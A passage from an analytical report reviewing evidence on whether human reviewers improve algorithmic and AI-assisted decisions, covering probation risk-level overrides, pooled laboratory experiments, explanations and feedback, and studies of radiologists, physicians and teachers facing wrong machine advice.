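Much of the overall fall reflects judicial policy more than officers' judgement of individuals. The policy recommended starting people convicted of sex offences at the highest level while officers assessed them more fully, and 93 percent of the people in the first row were placed at that level. With nearly everyone at the same level, the levels could do little to distinguish those who would reoffend from those who wouldn't. The discretionary overrides are a better test of professional judgement, and for them the fall was 0.04.

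The AUC figures could also understate the damage, because they compare these people only with one another. If officers had moved them all up one level, the AUC within the group would not have changed, even if they were now all rated too high relative to everyone else under supervision.

In *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision*, Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten (2016) used 58,524 assessments from the federal Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA). Officers had overridden 9.4 percent of them. The researchers compared people whom officers had moved to a higher risk level with people who had the same original level and stayed at it.

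| Original level | Arrested within a year, level unchanged | Arrested within a year, moved to "high" |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 4.0% | 4.2% |
| Low/moderate | 10.9% | 10.8% |
| Moderate | 21.0% | 21.0% |
| High | 32.0% | – |

The people whom officers moved to the top level were later arrested at the rate their original scores implied. The few whom officers moved down seemed to fit their new level, but the two groups large enough to report included only 82 people and six arrests in total.

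An override also changes how officers treat a person. Low-risk people whom officers moved to the top level had 3.1 contacts a month with the probation service, compared with 1.1 for those left at low risk. Among all low-risk people, 55 percent of those with an override received treatment under contract, compared with 10 percent of those without one. So perhaps the officers were right about the danger and the extra attention averted it. The 2020 paper rejects this explanation because the overall re-arrest rate was 15.0 percent under both classifications. That argument fails because both rates cover the same 27,480 people, so they would be equal regardless of what supervision had achieved.

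The pattern of the 2016 results is a better reason for doubt. If supervision explained them, it must have cancelled the extra danger almost exactly at every level, lowering an arrest rate that would otherwise have been about 32 percent to 4 percent in one group and 21 percent in another. Supervision may well have prevented some arrests, but it is hard to believe that it produced the whole pattern.

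Studies of other tools mostly agree. Several concern the Level of Service/Case Management Inventory (LS/CMI), a risk tool for adult offenders, and its relatives:

- Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo (2012), in *Predictive Validity of a General Risk/Needs Assessment Inventory on Sexual Offender Recidivism*, studied 1,905 Canadians convicted of sex crimes and 24,245 convicted of other crimes. Officers overrode 35.1 percent of the first group and 15.1 percent of the second, and the adjusted levels predicted every measure of reoffending less well.
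- *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory*, on the Ontario version, found overrides in 15.4 percent of cases, 94.1 percent of them upward. The adjusted levels were generally the poorer predictors.
- Guay and Parent (2018), in *Broken Legs, Clinical Overrides, and Recidivism Risk*, studied 3,646 Canadians. Officers overrode only 237 of them and lowered the level for 144 of those. The AUC for the 237 still fell, so neither frequent overriding nor excessive caution can be the whole explanation.

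However, in McCafferty's 2015 study of 11,008 young people in Ohio, which Cohen and colleagues summarize, officers overrode 7 percent of cases, and the loss of validity was not statistically significant. None of the studies they review found that overrides improved prediction.

The reasons federal officers gave for their overrides help explain why. Substance abuse was the most common, at 25 percent of discretionary overrides, and more than half of the reasons concerned things the PCRA had already counted. This looks like the double counting of shared information that Amin and his co-authors describe. Other officers cited electronic monitoring or unpaid fines, which make more work for the officer without necessarily making the person more dangerous. Few of these reasons are "broken legs", meaning rare, decisive facts that the tool leaves out. Developers of such tools have suggested that officers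 should override no more than 10 percent of assessments, and perhaps only 2 or 3 percent.

### Were the comparisons fair to the experts?

Critics object that many of the older studies denied experts their usual information. A clinician who normally meets the patient might have received only the test scores used in the formula. Such a study tests how well people combine facts, but it excludes the private information that would make a reviewer most useful. The results give this objection some support, because clinicians had more information than the formula in most of the eight studies where they outperformed it.

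More often, though, extra information has not been enough. Grove and colleagues found that clinicians did relatively worse when the evidence included interviews. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) begins with parole decisions in Pennsylvania, where officials had their normal files and interviews. Their ratings correlated at most 0.06 with what prisoners did after release, compared with 0.22 for a formula that used three facts from the record. Both correlations are weak, and both leave out the prisoners whom the board kept in prison. The federal probation officers also had whatever they normally learn about a person, but their upward overrides still did not pick out the people more likely to be arrested.

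A second complaint is that the outcome used to compare them favours the formula. Its designers fit it to a recorded event such as arrest, which is not the same as crime, and researchers then score the expert on that event too. An officer who raises the risk level of a man convicted of a sex offence may be worried about a rare, terrible crime, not an arrest for shoplifting. Researchers have partly tested this complaint by counting narrower outcomes. In the 2016 federal data, 0.6 percent of low-risk people were arrested for violence within a year, whether officers had moved them to the top level or left their level unchanged, compared with 8.7 percent of those who scored as high risk. A 2016 study of Canadian youths by Schmidt and colleagues, which appears in the same review as McCafferty's, found that overrides also weakened the prediction of sexual reoffending. But the sample included only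 204 young people with sexual offences, too few to show much about rare crimes.

The objection that I find hardest to dismiss would be that predicting well is not the same as deciding well.

A probation officer decides how closely to supervise someone and whether to offer treatment. The right choice depends partly on whether the person would benefit, which a risk score does not measure. For example, a low-risk person with a serious addiction may benefit a good deal from treatment, and raising their risk level would then be a sensible decision even though it was a poor forecast. The override studies cannot show how often this happens, because they did not measure the effects of the extra contacts and treatment.

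Caution is a weaker defence of upward overrides. An agency that reasonably fears a missed violent offence more than a wasted appointment can lower the thresholds between levels and supervise more people closely, beginning with those whose scores were just below the old threshold. Upward overrides like those in the federal data direct the same effort to people who were no more likely to be arrested than others with the same original level.

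Cohen and colleagues nevertheless advise against abolishing overrides. Officers who cannot change a level may supervise people more closely than it requires, or adjust the answers they enter until the tool produces the level they want. Adjusting the answers would change the score itself, and researchers would no longer have an original level to compare with the adjusted one.

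## Laboratory experiments on people who review machine advice

The probation studies compared people whose assessments officers had chosen to override with people whose assessments they had not, and closer supervision may have changed some of the outcomes. Laboratory experiments avoid both problems. The researcher picks cases with known answers, assigns participants at random to decide with or without the machine, and can run the machine alone on the same cases. The experiments are less realistic, though, because participants usually judge strangers from a dataset and their mistakes harm nobody.

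### Full delegation against adjustable advice

Few experiments test human review as directly as Sele and Chugunova's. Participants, about half of them students at a technical university in Zurich, predicted the percentile ranks of 20 American high-school students in a national maths test. They saw nine facts about each student, such as the family's socio-economic status and the student's favourite subject, and chose whether to receive estimates from a statistical model or from another person. The researchers had selected human estimates within two percentiles of the model's, so the choice of source made almost no difference to the estimate. One group of 108 had to submit the estimate unchanged, and the other 184 participants could adjust it.

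The machine's unchanged estimates differed from the true rank by 17.4 percentiles on average, and the predictions of people who could adjust them differed by 18.0. That loss of accuracy is small given that people changed 63 percent of the estimates, so their good and bad changes must have largely cancelled out.

Sele and Chugunova were more worried about the worst estimates, those at least 26 percentiles from the truth. Participants adjusted 60 percent of these, compared with 64 percent of the rest, and made smaller changes when they did. The researchers concluded that people had failed to act as an "emergency brake". But the participants had only the same nine facts as the model. If a student with an ordinary profile came near the top of the country, they could not have known it from those facts, so they could hardly have been expected to find the large errors. A fairer test would include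 mistakes that a careful reader could detect.

Participants also chose the model over the human source more often when they could change the estimate (about 73 percent of the time) than when they had to accept it (66 percent). If an agency's staff would otherwise ignore a good model, the agency might gain more from letting them adjust its estimates than it would lose through poor adjustments. The experiment can't measure that gain, because the human source was as accurate as the model.

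### The pooled results

A single experiment with one task is weak evidence about review in general. The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues is more useful because it combines 370 results from 106 experiments. These came from 74 papers, selected from the 5,126 they screened.

Their measure, Hedges' g, expresses differences in standard deviations of participants' scores so that results from different tasks can be compared. It includes a small correction because small samples exaggerate the effect. If participants' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a g of −0.23 means that accuracy falls by 2.3 points. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

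Those labels are a poor guide to practical importance, because the spread of scores depends partly on how many cases each person judges. Suppose all participants are equally skilled and right 69 percent of the time. Luck alone would give their scores a standard deviation of about 9 points if each judged 25 cases, and under 5 points if each judged 100. The same four-point loss would be a g of roughly −0.43 in the shorter experiment and −0.86 in the longer one.

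The table gives the pooled results for the combined system, split by which party did better alone.

| Combined system compared with | All 370 results | Machine better alone (249) | Human better alone (121) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.40 |
| Better of the two | −0.23 | −0.54 | 0.46 |
| Machine alone | 0.30 | −0.53 | 2.20 |

When the machine alone outperforms the human alone, the last two rows show the same comparison. Their values differ slightly because they come from separate statistical models. The same is true of 0.40 and 0.46 in the last column.

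The main finding was a loss of 0.23 against the better of the two (95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). But the bottom row is the one that shows whether review improves an automated decision. The average there is a gain of 0.30, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.62, so the evidence is compatible with no average effect. That average also combines opposite results, because adding a person helped greatly when the machine was worse than the person and did harm when the machine was better. An agency that automates a decision because the machine outperforms its staff should expect an effect closer to −0.53 than to 0.30.

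The results also depended on the kind of answer. For yes-or-no answers, which most resemble benefit and bail decisions, the combined system scored 0.17 below the machine alone, but the interval (−0.47 to 0.13) included zero. It scored 0.77 below the machine for numerical estimates and 0.87 above it for choices among several categories.

Vaccaro and her co-authors found signs that journals had favoured positive results on augmentation, but none for synergy. The estimated gain of 0.64 over the human alone may therefore be too high.

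### Why the stronger party matters

When the machine alone outperformed people alone, people who received its advice closed about three-fifths of the gap between their unaided score and the machine's. Following the advice helped them considerably, but they still fell short of the machine because they didn't follow it often enough or departed from it in the wrong cases. When people alone outperformed the machine, people and machine together did better than either did alone.

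Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine. The experiment on hotel reviews and bird pictures fits this explanation. People working alone were more accurate than the machine on the bird pictures, and their review raised accuracy from the machine's 73 percent to 90 percent, so they must have corrected at least 63 percent of its errors. They were less accurate than the machine on the fake reviews, and their review lowered accuracy from 73 to 69 percent. If they corrected a fifth of the machine's errors on that task, they must also have changed about 13 percent of its right answers to wrong ones.

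This explanation is still a hypothesis, because the tasks also differed in other ways. For example, people have looked at pictures all their lives but have probably had very little practice at detecting fake hotel reviews.

Dividing the work between a person and a machine may help more than asking the person to check all of it. In more than 95 percent of the combined systems in the pool, a person made the final decision after seeing the machine's output. Only three experiments fixed in advance which parts of the work each would do. In one of them, by Hemmer and colleagues, a model learned to predict how well people would classify each picture and gave them the ones they were predicted to classify better than the machine. Accuracy was 84 percent, compared with 67 percent for people alone and 75 percent for the machine alone. In another, people edited summaries that a machine had drafted, and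 the results were worse than summaries people wrote unaided. Across the three experiments, the average gain over the better of the person or machine alone was 0.22, but the interval was far too wide to rule out a loss.

Tasks in which people created something, such as text or computer code, also looked more promising than decisions. The combined system outperformed the better party by 0.19 on creative tasks and fell short by 0.27 on decisions. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant, but the gain on creative tasks, which rests on 34 results, was not.

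All of these experiments were published before July 2023, and machines have since improved greatly. The pooled effect against the better party rose from −0.56 for papers published in 2020 to 0.11 for those published in the first half of 2023, which Vaccaro and her co-authors treat as a possible sign of progress. But researchers studied different tasks each year, and in the same team's 2026 analysis of generative AI the effect was again negative, at −0.35. In the 2026 experiment with GPT-5-mini described earlier, choosing between people and the model by confidence brought almost no gain. As machines improve, they will outperform people on more tasks, and review did worst on tasks where the machine alone was better. Better designs for review might offset this, but the pooled results include too few of them to tell.

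### Calibrated reliance and explanations

A reviewer who can't judge how reliable the machine is has little basis for choosing which outputs to override. Green and Chen tested whether people can make this judgment in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019). They proposed that people who use an algorithm should predict more accurately than they would without it, should correctly judge its performance and their own and rely on it accordingly, and should treat its advice the same way regardless of the race or sex of the person concerned.

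Members of the public, recruited online, predicted either whether defendants would break the terms of pretrial release or whether borrowers would fail to repay their loans. For the defendants, the model was trained on data about 47,141 people whom American courts had released, using five facts about each person, such as age and number of prior arrests. The experiment varied how participants saw the model's prediction and what they had to do with it.

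Almost every version made people more accurate than they were without the model, but none met the other two standards. Participants could not tell how accurate they or the model had been, did not rely on the model more when it performed better, and responded to its advice in racially biased ways. They struggled with the selective overriding that the override condition requires. Green and Chen caution that judges and loan officers might behave differently from their participants.

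Many designers hoped that explanations would solve this problem. If a machine shows which facts led to its answer, a reviewer might notice when it has relied on something irrelevant. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled experiments from 27 articles on classification tasks. People who received advice with an explanation did better than people who received no advice (4,589 participants), but only slightly better than people who received advice without an explanation (7,706 participants). The type of explanation made no clear difference, whether it listed the important facts, gave similar examples or described what would have changed the answer. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true benefit may be even smaller.

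Neither of Haag's comparisons includes the machine alone, so they don't show whether a reviewer with an explanation does better than the machine. Vaccaro and colleagues did include that baseline. The human and machine together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.25 when the machine gave an explanation and by 0.21 when it didn't, a difference that was not statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers should pay less attention to explanations.

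### Feedback

One reply is that participants had no chance to learn how useful the explanations were. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, recorded how the experiments in the same 74 papers were set up. Typically, participants attended one session, had no practice and judged about 30 cases without finding out whether they had been right. Only ten papers included conditions in which participants learned the correct answers during the experiment.

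The table shows the estimated effect relative to the better of human and machine. The ranges are 95 percent credible intervals, which have a 95 percent probability of containing the true value if the statistical model is right.

| | Without feedback | With feedback | Estimated difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All studies | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | 0.34 (−0.01 to 0.69) |
| Studies with explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | 0.60 (0.00 to 0.94) |

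Across all the studies, the evidence that feedback matters is weak. It is stronger in studies where the machine also explained its answers, perhaps because people need feedback to learn which explanations to believe. In studies without explanations, feedback appeared to make no difference.

None of the 74 papers compared the same task with and without feedback, so the studies that gave feedback may have differed in other ways that made synergy easier. The direction of the results did hold when Berger and colleagues controlled for other study features one at a time. They describe their findings as correlational and call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

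They also examined three datasets that recorded each decision in order. Participants learned to agree with a better-performing machine only when they had informative signals. This learning is useful, but to outperform the machine they would also have to learn which of its answers are wrong.

In nearly all of the results with feedback, participants learned the answer after every case. Sele and Chugunova withheld feedback because people who use machine advice often do not learn the outcome promptly. A benefits office, for example, may never learn that it refused an honest claimant. If review needs feedback to work, an agency would have to create it, perhaps by having a second team investigate a sample of decisions and report back to the reviewers.

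### Whether participants could have found the right answer

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) object to how researchers interpret these experiments in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*. They argue that researchers can call a participant's decision biased or flawed only if they gave the participant enough information to identify the best choice. They would judge the decision against what a perfectly rational person could have done with that information. By this standard, someone who takes an umbrella because the forecast gave a high chance of rain has decided well even if the day stays dry.

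They illustrate the problem with a hypothetical study of flight bookings. Participants are told that a model predicts delays with 80 percent accuracy, but not how often flights are delayed. Suppose the model is right about 80 percent of delayed flights and 80 percent of punctual ones. If half of all flights are delayed, a warning of delay is right 80 percent of the time and people should heed it. If only a tenth are delayed, the same warning is right 31 percent of the time and people should usually ignore it. Participants cannot know which case applies, so a researcher who says they trusted the model too much is judging them on information they were not given.

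Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies published between 2018 and 2021. In 39 of them the task had a right answer, and all 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 gave participants enough information to work out the best decision in at least one condition, and only 7 consistently used the same rule to pay participants and to judge their decisions.

Sele and Chugunova's experiment has a version of the payment problem. The bonus fell in steps and reached zero once a prediction was more than 25 percentiles off, while the researchers' measure of accuracy counted every percentile of error. A participant who wanted the most money had no reason to care whether a bad prediction missed by 30 percentiles or 50. It isn't clear whether this mismatch caused any of the small loss in accuracy.

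The objection casts more doubt on explanations of why people did badly than on the measured results. Hullman and her co-authors accept that a randomized experiment can show whether advice changed average accuracy, even if participants were poorly informed. So the loss of 0.54 where the machine was better still describes what happened in those experiments, but better-informed reviewers may not show the same loss. An experienced official, unlike an online participant, probably has some idea of how many claims are fraudulent. But agencies can also leave their staff poorly informed, as DWP does by hiding the risk score from its officials.

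### Rare errors, real stakes and long use

In the peer review file published by *Nature Human Behaviour*, a referee objected to the 2024 meta-analysis's focus on average performance. The referee argued that high-stakes fields keep people involved because of unusual cases and serious mistakes, which averages do not capture. Software that is right 99 percent of the time can still bring down a system with the remaining 1 percent. Vaccaro and her co-authors accepted the point and added a passage recommending measures that weight errors by severity. Their pooled figures still do not weight errors this way, so they cannot show whether people prevented a few disasters while adding many small errors.

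Ordinary laboratory experiments are poorly suited to measuring how well people catch rare errors. If a machine is right 99 percent of the time and each participant judges 30 cases chosen at random, about 74 percent of participants will never see an error. A researcher would need more than 330 participants to observe 100 responses to errors. In the hotel and bird experiment, the machine was wrong in more than a quarter of cases. People who see errors that often have good reason to stay alert, so the share they catch may not apply to an office where errors are rare.

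Participants in experiments also face different stakes from officials. Of the 370 results, 141 came from conditions that paid people for performance and 88 from conditions with no incentive; the papers did not report incentives for the rest. Even a paid participant does not have to explain a decision to an angry claimant or a supervisor. Fear of blame might make officials check more carefully, but it might also make them agree with the machine because agreement is easier to defend.

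Officials also seem to intervene less often than laboratory participants. Agudo and colleagues report that users of RisCanvi, a tool that predicts reoffending by prisoners in Catalonia, agree with it 96.8 percent of the time, and the federal probation officers discussed earlier overrode about one assessment in ten. Sele and Chugunova's participants changed nearly two-thirds of their estimates. These figures are not strictly comparable, because adjusting a number is a smaller step than changing someone's risk level. But officials who override so rarely could have a much lower false-override rate than laboratory participants, and perhaps a lower catch rate as well.

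All 370 results came from laboratory or online settings, and 332 of them came from single sessions. Human review could work better or worse over longer periods. An official who uses a tool for years may learn its weaknesses, if they ever find out how the cases turned out, or may stop reading the files. Expertise is easier to study in an experiment than long-term use. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference on average between experts and other participants, although experiments with professionals show a good deal of variation.

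Private information is harder to reproduce in the laboratory. A researcher who needs a known answer for every case usually gives participants a finished file, often with the same facts that the machine used, whereas an official can telephone the claimant or ask for a missing document.

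## Experiments with doctors, recruiters and other professionals

In the pooled laboratory experiments, experts did not differ clearly from other participants on average. But a radiologist who has read thousands of mammograms has a fair idea of how often a suspicious shadow turns out to be cancer, while few online volunteers know their assigned tasks that well. To make review useful, expertise would have to raise the catch rate by more than it raises the false-override rate. Researchers have tested this in several professions, mostly by giving professionals advice known to be wrong and counting how often they reject it.

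### Radiologists and planted errors

In the best-known experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. The researchers chose a suggested rating for each mammogram and presented it as the output of an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

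The table shows the results by experience. The group sizes come from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). The last column is the average of the two rates, weighted by the 28 right and 12 wrong suggestions in the main set.

| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Implied accuracy, 40 cases |
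|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% | 61.7% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64.4% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71.3% |
| Suggestions alone | – | 100% | 0% | 70.0% |

Experience helped considerably when the suggestions were wrong but made almost no difference when they were right, and all three groups departed from about a fifth of the right suggestions. Only the most experienced group, which had five people, was more accurate than the suggestions alone, by about one percentage point. If the suggestions had been right 90 percent of the time and these five had behaved the same way, their accuracy would have been about 79 percent.

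The radiologists saw a suggestion with every mammogram, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have done alone. Some of the 12 mammograms may have been hard to rate anyway, so the advice may not explain the whole fall from about 80 percent to 20 percent among inexperienced radiologists. But *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites a 2004 study with a similar result, in which experienced physicians failed to overrule wrong computer advice on mammograms in 33 to 48 percent of cases.

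### Radiologists and a real tool's mistakes

*Automation bias in action*, a newer study by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, used real mistakes made by a commercial AI product. It tracked the eye movements of ten readers from England's breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers judged the cases without AI and then, six weeks later, with it. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report by the radiology news site AuntMinnie, gives the results as published in July 2026.

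The test set had 60 cases. The tool had found 26 cancers and missed 14, and it had flagged 14 of the 20 normal mammograms. On the 14 missed cancers, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) was 71 percent unaided, or about ten cancers, and 39 percent with the tool, or five or six. On these cases, readers using the tool did better than the tool alone, which would have found none of the cancers, but worse than readers working unaided.

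With the tool, the readers correctly cleared 39 percent of the 14 false alarms, up from 21 percent without it, even though the tool had marked something suspicious on every one. This is probably because the tool also displayed a score for each mark, and a low score may have reassured them. On one normal mammogram, the scores were 10 and 35 out of 100, and the number of readers who wrongly marked it fell from six to two.

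These results cover only the tool's errors. A full comparison would include the 26 cancers it marked correctly, where it may well have helped. Two-thirds of the cases were cancers, a far higher share than in ordinary screening, and everyone read the cases without the tool first, so practice could have affected the second round. The changes in eye movements were statistically significant but tiny (0.44 fixations a second instead of 0.47 on the missed cancers), and I would not rely on them much as an explanation.

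Other experiments have found a benefit. In RSNA's *AI Spots More Lesions on Mammograms*, 12 radiologists read examinations from 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer. With AI support, the radiologists detected cancer more accurately and spent more time looking at the regions that contained lesions. The researchers also scored the AI alone on the same examinations. The tool gave its natural mix of right and wrong suggestions, so this experiment is a better guide to the average effect of advice than one built around errors, but a weaker guide to what happens when the advice is wrong.

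### Why good advice did not help

Dratsch and colleagues' radiologists accepted too much bad advice, but the main problem in another experiment was that radiologists made too little use of good advice. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) varied whether professional radiologists saw the AI's predictions, contextual information that the AI lacked, both or neither. The researchers planted no errors. On average, the contextual information improved the radiologists' performance, but the AI's predictions did not. An August 2026 version of the paper reports the same two results.

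The second result is direct experimental support for the argument from private information. The first needs explaining, because an accurate prediction should help a person who uses it well. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists made two mistakes. They gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and they treated those predictions as independent of what they had seen themselves, although both rest on the same image. The latter mistake is the correlation neglect in Amin and colleagues' model, here measured in professionals.

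Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless someone can correct these mistakes, most cases should go to either a radiologist or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI assistance. This goes further than the selective referral described earlier, because the radiologist who receives a doubtful case would not see the AI's prediction.

The same radiologist can follow advice too readily in some cases and give it too little weight in others. In the mammogram experiment, readers accepted most of the wrong suggestions and still rejected a fifth of the right ones. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, suggest how this can happen. In their online fact-checking experiment, people responded too little to the AI's predictions, largely because they overrated their own judgement. They also put in less effort when the AI was confident. People who overrate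 their own judgement will reverse more of the AI's right answers, and if they also look less carefully, they will miss more of its confident mistakes. Encouraging them to trust the AI more would reduce the wrong reversals but might lead them to miss even more mistakes.

In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, a language model working alone outscored doctors who could consult it. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, a review, describes doctors who reject accurate suggestions that conflict with their first impressions and accept wrong ones that agree with them. Tests on written cases favour the model somewhat, because someone has already examined the patient and chosen which facts to write down. These tests measure how well doctors use a model's answer once a case has been written up, which is only part of a doctor's work.

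The pattern extends beyond medicine. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, compared teams that checked whether published results in quantitative social science could be reproduced. People with AI assistance did better than the AI-led teams but no better than people working without AI. The AI-led teams still included people, so they only approximate AI working alone.

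### A machine that gradually fails

A deployed system can get worse, for example after a software fault or a change in the patients it is used on. One common reason for keeping a human reviewer is the expectation that a person would notice. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this with heart sounds in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*.

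Forty-eight participants, whom the paper calls physicians, classified 40 recordings as normal or abnormal in four blocks of ten. Each recording came with advice that the researchers edited by hand. The advice was right 90 percent of the time in the first block, 60 percent in the second, 50 percent in the third and never in the fourth. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as a further sign of a malfunction. Half the participants saw the advice first. The other half gave their own answer before seeing the advice and could then change it, so their first answers measured how well they did alone.

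Accuracy with the advice fell from 81 percent in the first block to 58 percent in the last. In the first block, people with the advice did worse than the machine alone, which was right 90 percent of the time. In the other three, they did better than the machine but worse than people judging unaided. The reviewers therefore partly compensated for the machine's errors once it began to fail, but patients would have been better off in those blocks without the machine. Unaided accuracy did not fall significantly over the four blocks, so it is unlikely that the later recordings were simply harder.

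Few participants realized what was happening. When asked afterwards for their impressions, six of the 48 mentioned that the system had become less reliable. That number rose to 18 when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system. The advice in the last block was always wrong, so anyone who had worked this out could have scored 100 percent by reversing it.

The participants can be defended on grounds similar to Hullman and colleagues' objection to judging people on information they were never given. The instructions said that the AI had been 96 percent accurate in validation. If a doctor is right about 80 percent of heart sounds, believes the 96 percent figure, and assumes that the AI's mistakes are unrelated to their own, they should expect the AI to be right in six out of every seven disagreements, so it is sensible to defer to it.

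That defence weakens as the disagreements accumulate. The same doctor should expect to disagree with the machine on about two recordings in ten, but in the last block would have disagreed on eight in ten. Even without learning any of the right answers, someone who kept count could have inferred that either the machine or their own hearing had gone badly wrong. Many participants seem to have doubted their hearing. In the group that judged first, participants' confidence in their initial answers declined over the blocks, although those answers had not become less accurate, and it declined sooner than their trust in the AI.

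Warning people may not be enough either. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, cites chest X-ray research in which clinicians followed wrong advice even after being told that the system was unreliable. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers should share the job of detecting malfunctions, since they can follow a system's output over many patients. A hospital could, for instance, track how often its doctors as a group disagree with the system, and would see a jump from 20 to 80 percent within days.

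The trial leaves some doubt about how far experience would protect against this. Eighteen of the 48 participants were final-year medical students, and only 11 were experienced physicians. Schlicker and colleagues found that experience did not affect the results, but with numbers this small they could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The machine also went from good to useless in a single sitting, and participants could not examine the patient or look at any other test.

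### Judging before seeing the advice

Reviewers who commit to an answer before seeing the machine's should find it easier to weigh its advice against their own view. The earlier experiment on predicting re-arrest found no clear gain from this. Schlicker and colleagues' trial was a harder test because it involved professionals and a failing machine.

Judging first did not help there. In the last block, participants who judged first scored 52 percent and those who saw the advice first scored 65 percent, the reverse of what the researchers had predicted. I would not conclude that judging first does harm, because the difference is about 1.75 standard errors, which chance could produce fairly easily, and the two groups hardly differed over the four blocks as a whole. The trial does show that people will abandon a correct answer they have already given. In the last block, the machine contradicted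 every correct first answer, and the participants who judged first were less accurate after seeing the advice than before.

*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked radiology residents why they changed their rating or their confidence after seeing the AI's assessment, having first judged the images without it. Their reasons for changing a rating were split fairly evenly between noticing a finding they had overlooked, which the AI had pointed out, and trusting the AI more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. Judging first is supposed to encourage people to look at the image again and revise their rating if needed. Becoming more confident because the AI agrees is closer to counting the same evidence twice, at least when both have relied on the same image.

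Reviewers also don't always act on a judgement they have committed to. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast imaging simulation, residents saw incorrect risk estimates. Their BI-RADS ratings became slightly less accurate, but the decline was not statistically significant. Their recommendations for managing the patient worsened much more, so an experiment that scored only the diagnosis would have missed most of the damage. In 19.4 percent of the cases they had rated correctly, residents still changed the plan to follow the wrong estimate. The opposite combination, a wrong rating with the right plan, occurred in 4.3 percent of evaluations.

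### Teachers told that a machine or a colleague gave the mark

The experiments described so far don't show whether the problem is specific to machines, because people may defer to any opinion they see first. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) separated these two explanations by changing only how the opinion was labelled.

Researchers sent 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise that already had a mark of 5 out of 10. Half the teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, and half that an algorithm had. The mark was wrong in both versions of the exercise. One version had four of five answers correct and deserved 8, and the other had only one correct and deserved 2. The teachers could see from a list which answers were right, so working out the fair mark took a little arithmetic and no expertise. The researchers measured how far each teacher's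 own mark was from the fair one.

When the original mark was too harsh, teachers' final marks were on average 1.39 points from the fair mark if a colleague had supposedly given the original and 1.59 points if an algorithm had. The difference was 0.20 points, or 14 percent. After adjusting for the teachers' subject, county and other characteristics, it was 0.30 points, or 22 percent, which is the paper's headline figure. When the original mark was too generous, the averages were about 1.9 points for a colleague and 1.8 for an algorithm, and the difference was not statistically significant.

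The label therefore matters, but less than the planted mark itself. Adding up the answers gave a mark of 2, so a teacher who kept the planted 5 would be 3 points out. On average, teachers were still between 1.4 and 1.9 points out, whoever had supposedly made the mistake, so they left roughly half of an obvious error in place. Some of that may not be deference, because a lenient teacher might give a weak pupil more than 2 anyway, and the experiment had no group that marked the same work without seeing a 5.

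Goulas and colleagues attribute much of the label's effect on harsh marks to teachers' views of the algorithm's ability. I find this the least convincing part of the paper, because teachers rated the algorithm's ability after they had given their own mark, and in both versions they rated the human grader as more able. The effect also appeared mainly among younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those comfortable with technology. The researchers advise caution about these comparisons because some of the differences could be due to chance, but the results don't support the hope that technically confident staff will be the best reviewers.

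Professionals sometimes catch a machine's errors more often than a colleague's. In breast screening, two people often read each mammogram in turn. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* examined what happened when AI did the first reading. When the first reading was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that reading had come from the AI rather than a person. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI (80.8 percent, against 85.0 percent with two human readers), because at the threshold used the AI raised more false alarms than a human first reader did, and the second readers' higher catch rate did not make up for the additional errors.

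### Recruiters and lenders given fair or discriminatory advice

Reviewers may notice that a recommendation is biased and not object to it, whereas people generally agree on what counts as an error in reading a mammogram or marking an exam. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) studied this with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

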